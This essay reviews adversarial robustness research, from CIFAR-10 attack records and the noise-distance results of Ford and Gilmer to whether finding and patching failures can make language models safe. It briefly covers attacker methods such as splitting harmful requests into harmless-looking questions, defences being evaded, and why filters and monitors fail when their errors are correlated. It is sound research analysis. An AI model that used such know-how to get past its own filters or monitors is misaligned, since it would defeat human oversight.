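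- Many judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.
- A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses.
- A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe, so the test must also measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks.

People aren't always better judges, since a non-expert can't tell whether bomb instructions would work. Companies may also change their models without notice, and outside researchers then can't repeat their tests.

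Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and he doubts anyone can do this for a language model. Yet mistakes are common even in testing image defences. In the talk, he tests a defence from a leading security conference that has 92% clean accuracy. Its designers' own attack raises accuracy on a subset of images to 100%, although an attack should lower it. Carlini changes one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy falls to 5%.

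### From images to other systems

Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 has no strong defence, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible. Rando and colleagues conclude that a field that can't make progress on carefully defined problems has little hope of making progress on vaguer ones. Carlini co-wrote that paper, so his talk isn't independent support.

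Carlini advises alignment researchers to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial example problem as a special case. This is the strictest form of the argument, because solving the larger problem would also solve the smaller one. It applies directly to models that accept images, where an attacker can again use gradients to choose how to change the pixels.

For a text-only model, the argument is an analogy. It works only if the image problem is at least as easy as the text problem in every respect that matters, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

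### What is unusually hard about the image problem

An image counts as a failure if any change within the budget makes the model misclassify it. Gilmer and colleagues cite a result on artificial high-dimensional data where an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Nobody has shown that photographs behave this way, but the result illustrates how much stricter this standard is than ordinary accuracy.

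Carlini concedes that the problem may be too hard, since the attacker knows the entire network and can change every pixel. He also grants that text has far fewer dimensions, perhaps a thousand tokens compared with a million values in a large image. But a thousand tokens with 100,000 options each make 10^5,000 possible texts, more than the roughly 10^3,780 images within the budget around one CIFAR-10 picture. The size of the input space therefore doesn't show which problem is easier.

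A language model may also have a simpler goal than an image classifier, which has to keep naming the correct class. A model that must never explain how to build explosives can refuse to do so in every context. Rando and colleagues mention this view but reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

Some of the difficulty also comes from CIFAR-10's small training set and from invalid images, which a classifier that matched human judgment would get wrong.

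#### Defences outside the model

The CIFAR-10 classifier has to assign every image to one of ten classes, with no option to decline and no other safeguards. A deployed system can have several safeguards. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site could ban an attacker after one forbidden upload and let users report what the classifier missed. A phone that recognizes faces can check depth as well as the picture.

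One of their experiments shows why limiting attempts could help. They fooled the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by drawing random lines across handwritten digits, without any knowledge of the network's weights. The median number of tries was six, so a system that blocked people after five failed tries would have stopped about half of these attacks.

The order of moves also matters, because if attackers settle on a method before the defender trains, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. In the standard image test, the attacker designs each change against the finished network. Jain and colleagues consider that test too strict for many language model systems, and propose limiting the attacker's computing budget and keeping parts of the defence secret.

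These safeguards also have weaknesses. Jain and colleagues' text filter also rejected about one in ten ordinary requests. They note that attackers have broken detectors of adversarial images even when the weights were secret, and that in theory a strong detector should be as hard to build as a robust classifier. Rando and colleagues add that outsiders can't properly test defences that are secret and complicated. Later updates and limits on attempts don't depend on a perfect detector, so they are the better objection to the best-case argument.

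#### Larger models

Large pre-trained models may represent concepts such as "cat" or "harmful" well enough that small changes to an input no longer cause errors. GPT-4's answers on attacked images, reported by Bartoldson and colleagues, are weak evidence for this. If GPT-4 also correctly classified every image that the record network did, its accuracy on the attacked images would be 85.3%. But the attack targeted a different network, so this figure isn't GPT-4's robust accuracy.

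*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that more capable systems will not necessarily be more robust, contrary to a common assumption. It cites AlphaZero, which has superhuman skill at board games but is highly vulnerable to attack. Worst-case performance may therefore keep lagging behind average performance.

Some researchers look for signals of harmful behaviour inside a language model and use them to stop it. Rando and colleagues note that similar methods seemed to detect adversarial images until new attacks defeated them.

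### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than the popular scenario of altering it slightly so that self-driving cars ignore it, and it works on every car. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop or re-film the video to avoid automatic detection, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers can make a new image from scratch.

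An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassifies 6.3% of clean test images, so this takes about 16 tries on average. It would take about 200 against the best normally trained CIFAR-10 network, which has an error rate of 0.5%, so adversarial training has made the system less secure against this attacker.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of this. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He recommends weighting clean and robust accuracy by how often attacks are expected. By that measure, if the best ordinary network classifies every attacked input wrongly, Bartoldson and colleagues' network is the better choice once more than about 7% of inputs are attacks.

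Later work suggests that the doubts about realism lasted. *Ares* (2022) reports that the usual threat model still fails to motivate people who build machine learning systems. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) concludes that many threats are too unlikely to justify the loss of accuracy, or are better handled outside the model.

Small changes are worth studying for reasons besides security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats them as a measure of how differently people and machines make decisions. Carlini adds that an adversary gives a good estimate of the worst case, since a failure that nobody can cause on purpose is unlikely to happen by accident.

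The criticism by Gilmer and colleagues supports the view that the norm-bounded problem is a simplified one, because real attackers can make more kinds of changes. But real attackers also often know less about the system and get fewer attempts, so a low score under AutoAttack may overstate the danger in practice. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-bounded problem in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. So far, protection against norm-bounded attacks has carried over poorly to other kinds of attack.

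Norm-bounded image attacks are thus close to the easiest case for finding failures, labelling them and measuring progress. But the classifier's task is hard, because it must answer correctly for every allowed perturbation of each image, without refusing or relying on other safeguards. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 is a good reason to doubt that attacking and retraining alone will make a language model safe on every prompt, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a deployed system with other protections will fail.

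## What does the record imply about patching failures versus covering all attacks?

An adversarially trained classifier can still fail in three ways. The training attack may have missed some harmful changes to the training images. The classifier may also fail on altered versions of new images, since it hasn't trained on attacks against those images. And an attacker may use a kind of change that the training attack never made, such as bending the picture slightly. The simplest form of patching, searching harder for failures on the same training images, directly helps only with the first.

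The table gives one measurement for each gap, all on CIFAR-10.

| Where the failures are | Comparison | Robust accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that the training attack missed | Seven-step PGD against AutoAttack | 50.0% and 44.0% | 6 |
| New images | Training images against test images, same attack | almost 100% and 47% | about 50 |
| Other kinds of change | AutoAttack (ℓ∞) against four kinds of attack | 49.0% and 1.0% | 48 |

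The 6-point loss is for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, and its AutoAttack score comes from RobustBench. Schmidt and colleagues measured the loss on new images, and Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi measured the loss against other kinds of change in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). These losses come from different networks, so they can't be added together. The comparison of PGD with AutoAttack also uses what PGD misses around test images as a proxy for what it misses around training images.

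Within the usual CIFAR-10 threat model, then, the loss on new images is roughly eight times the loss to missed attacks.

### Searching harder around the same images

Six points is a high estimate of how much a better attack could lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD differs from that under AutoAttack by only about one point. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.02 points.

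The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack is larger when the training attack is weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a single-step method that scores 51.3% under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. So training needs a reasonably good attack, but beyond that, a better search can add only a few points of robust accuracy.

In the logged ResNet-18 run of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy at the early-stopping peak was 56.3% on the training images and 52.6% on the test images, a gap of less than four points. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) treats a smaller gap of this kind as better robust generalization. But the gap was small here because the network still failed on almost 44% of its training images. Further training fixed more of these failures, but robust accuracy on the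 test images fell.

With very few training images, patching can even leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training does. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) tested this with only 20 images from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, and an attack that changes the lighting. With early stopping in both cases, robust error averaged 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. With many training images, adversarial training helped. Although this experiment is very different from those on CIFAR-10, in both settings the value of an attack depends on how many different images it starts from.

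New images help much more than a better search does. Training one network design for longer, with twenty million generated images, raised its robust accuracy from 54.6% to 67.3%, about twice the gain that a perfect search could give the 2017 network.

### Widening the set of changes

Adding images of the same kind doesn't address attacks outside the allowed set. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks. It resisted the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack on 49.0% of test images, but it resisted an attack that slightly bends the image on only 4.8%. The 1.0% in the table is the share of images on which the network resisted all four attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, bending and colour changes.

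One response to a new attack is to add it to the training. Another is to define the allowed changes more broadly, so that training covers attacks nobody has listed. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this by allowing any change that people would hardly notice. Because no formula for human perception exists, they approximated it by passing the original and altered images through a neural network, scaling the internal values at each layer, and measuring the distance between the two sets of values. During training, they searched for harmful changes that kept this distance under a limit.

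In a test of the substitute, people saw pairs of images, each for one second, and said whether the two were the same. Across the various attacks, the distance computed with AlexNet, an older image recognition network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ AutoAttack | All four attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
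| ℓ∞ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, using the one with the highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, with AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The perceptual method used none of the four attacks in training, yet it did better against all of them together than the network trained on all four. Its training also took a quarter of the time. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a variant of the method reached 32.5% accuracy against five kinds of attack, compared with 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

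This is good evidence that a broad definition of the allowed changes can do better than a list of attacks. But the perceptual network lost 15 points of clean accuracy and 20 points of ℓ∞ robustness compared with ordinary ℓ∞ training. The strongest perceptual attack still fooled it on nine images out of ten, so it was far from robust to all the changes the definition allows.

### Why a rare failure can still be close

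Even if repeated patching makes failures very rare, an attacker may still need only a small change to reach one. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why by comparing random noise with the smallest change that causes an error.

Take a linear classifier and an image that it gets right, at a distance d from the boundary between two classes. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the image's values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. A noisy copy crosses the boundary when this part exceeds d. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

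$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the normal probability function from the Gaussian model.

| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | Distance if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1σ | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7σ | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 0.60 |

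Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from one in 100 to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error.

This feels surprising because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and small random changes to all of them add up to a large distance. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 5.54 from the original. Even if the classifier gets 99% of these copies right, an error lies at a distance of 0.23, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

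The same formula gives the error rate the linear classifier would need to be robust. To withstand the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it could misclassify at most about one in 3.5 million random samples of noise at σ = 0.1. The usual ℓ∞ budget is far more demanding if the weights are all the same size, since the attacker can then use every pixel equally well. The error rate in the same noise would have to be below about one in 10^67, which is too low to confirm by random testing.

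#### From linear classifiers to neural networks

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits. They tested five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Some were trained on ordinary images, some on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most. Its errors were farther away than predicted, so adversarial training increases the distance to the nearest error somewhat more than the lower error rate in noise would explain.

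Individual images can also have errors closer to them than the formula predicts. With noise at σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified one picture of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than predicted, so we can infer little about other kinds of error from a low rate of one kind.

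The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also gives an exact limit for any classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies are within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and no other shape can keep the errors farther away. The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the clean image at their center, so a classifier could in principle keep errors away from clean images while still failing in noise. The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is roughly such a case, because it withstands small changes but is no better in noise.

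Counting failures is a poor way to judge how safe patching has made an image. Each patch may remove a misclassified region that random noise would have hit, which lowers the error rate. But an attacker doesn't sample at random and instead searches for the closest misclassified region that remains.

Ford and colleagues also tried to remove the errors by training on noisy images. At σ = 0.15, the network classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. A large gap between training and test accuracy therefore appears even without a search for the worst change to each image. Robustness to small attacks also didn't carry over to every ordinary change. At the most severe loss of contrast they tested, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55.3%, against 85.7% for the normally trained one.

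### How far is 0.1%?

Patching aims for fewer and fewer failures, and the pace so far gives a sense of how long it would take to reach a low failure rate. The best CIFAR-10 network's robust error fell from 56% in 2017 to 26% in 2024, slightly more than one halving in about seven years.

A robust error of 0.1% would mean ten failures in the 10,000 test images. Reaching that from 26% would require cutting the error by a factor of about 260, or halving it eight more times. That would take about 50 years at the average pace since 2017, or about 85 years at the slower pace since 2020.

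This sum illustrates how much is left to do and is not a forecast. The ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy predicted by Bartoldson and colleagues would stop progress after less than one and a half halvings of the error. The ceiling is partly due to attacked images that people can't recognize either, but leaving those out hardly shortens the distance. The record network's robust error on the remaining images is 20.5%, still almost eight halvings from 0.1%.

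The target is also hard to meet without an attack. The best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, so no classifier in the comparison meets the 0.1% standard even on those. Some of the errors may be due to incorrect labels. Reaching a 0.1% error rate on this benchmark would require better test data as well as better training.

### The argument that patching need not lead to safety

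Some AI safety researchers conclude from problems like this that a developer can keep finding and fixing failures without ever arriving at a safe system. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes situations, where good average performance is enough because no single action is catastrophic, from high-stakes ones, where the worst case matters because one failure could be catastrophic.

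DeepMind (2019) pointed out that the standard practice of training on one dataset and testing on another measures average performance, and proposed adversarial testing, robust training and formal verification to deal with the worst case. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a research agenda developed with guidance from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the same concern, that an advanced system might perform well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some input.

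The argument needs four premises:

- In some uses, a single failure could do serious and irreversible harm.
- The developer finds only some of the failures, and repairing those leaves others in place on new inputs.
- An attacker or an unusual situation will eventually trigger one that is left.
- Nothing outside the system will prevent the harm when that happens.

If all of these hold, every round of repairs can improve the system and still leave it unsafe. The failure rate may level off above zero, as it does in the CIFAR-10 scaling curves, or fall too slowly to matter. The developer may also be unable to tell that the system is unsafe, because a search may find no failures either because few remain or because the search has stopped working, as in catastrophic overfitting.

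Random testing is a weak substitute for a good search for failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than one input in a million, a developer needs about three million random tests with no failures. Even then, the result holds only for inputs like the ones tested, and an attacker will choose different ones.

The CIFAR-10 results directly support only the premise that repairs leave failures on new inputs, and they support it well for image classifiers trained on a fixed set of photographs. How far the evidence applies to other systems depends on whether image attacks are close to the best case for this method, which is doubtful in some respects. Certified training avoids the search for failures by proving that no allowed change causes one, but so far each proof covers only a given image, and the training greatly reduces accuracy.

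### Replies

One reply is that repairs can help with new inputs. With enough varied images, what a network learns from an attack on one image carries over to others, and robust accuracy has risen as the supply of images has grown. A developer with far more data than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images might keep improving robust accuracy for a long time.

The evidence for those gains is strong, but it supports a broader method than patching, since the extra images gave the attack new starting points. The gains also shrink, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that more scale alone is impractical and that progress needs more efficient training and better network designs. Extra images also don't protect against an attacker who warps the image, unless training includes that kind of change.

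**Average-case reliability.** Another reply is that a single failure could not do irreversible harm. This is true of many systems. If a photo-sorting program puts a dog among the cats, the owner can move the picture, and the developer can add it to the next training set. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem along these lines, into giving a system good feedback when its actions are hard to judge and avoiding catastrophic failures. Only the second part requires worst-case reliability.

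A mistake that happens once in a million ordinary uses becomes common if an attacker learns how to cause it and repeats it all day, so even minor failures can matter. Good average performance is therefore enough only if each failure does little harm and the operator can notice and correct failures faster than an attacker can exploit them.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes a more modest goal for high-stakes systems, in which a model must always behave acceptably and do well on average but need not be right every time. The CIFAR-10 test counts mistaking a cat for a dog as much as mistaking a truck for a bird, so its 26% error is a poor estimate of how often a system would do something unacceptable. Ziegler and colleagues worked on a narrower goal of this kind, a filter that rejects text in which someone gets hurt, and gave people a software tool to help them find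 its failures.

A developer can often add a filter, a monitor or a human check, so that preventing harm doesn't depend on the model alone. Suppose the model fails on one attack in 100 and a filter misses one harmful output in 100. If the two fail independently, one attack in 10,000 causes harm, even though neither the model nor the filter is especially reliable.

The weak assumption is that the model and the filter fail independently. If half the attacks that fool the model also fool the filter, harm gets through once in 200 attacks, compared with once in 100 without a filter. An attacker who can test inputs against both will look for attacks that fool both.

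How the developer uses the second layer also matters. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers helper systems that train or check a main AI system. A helper is more likely to be exploited if it supplies the main system's training signal, because training then favours any output that the helper wrongly scores well. The risk is lower for a tool that only inspects the main system, as long as the main system's training goal has little to do with the tool's output. By that reasoning, retraining the model on everything the monitor flags provides a round of patching but makes the monitor less useful as a separate check.
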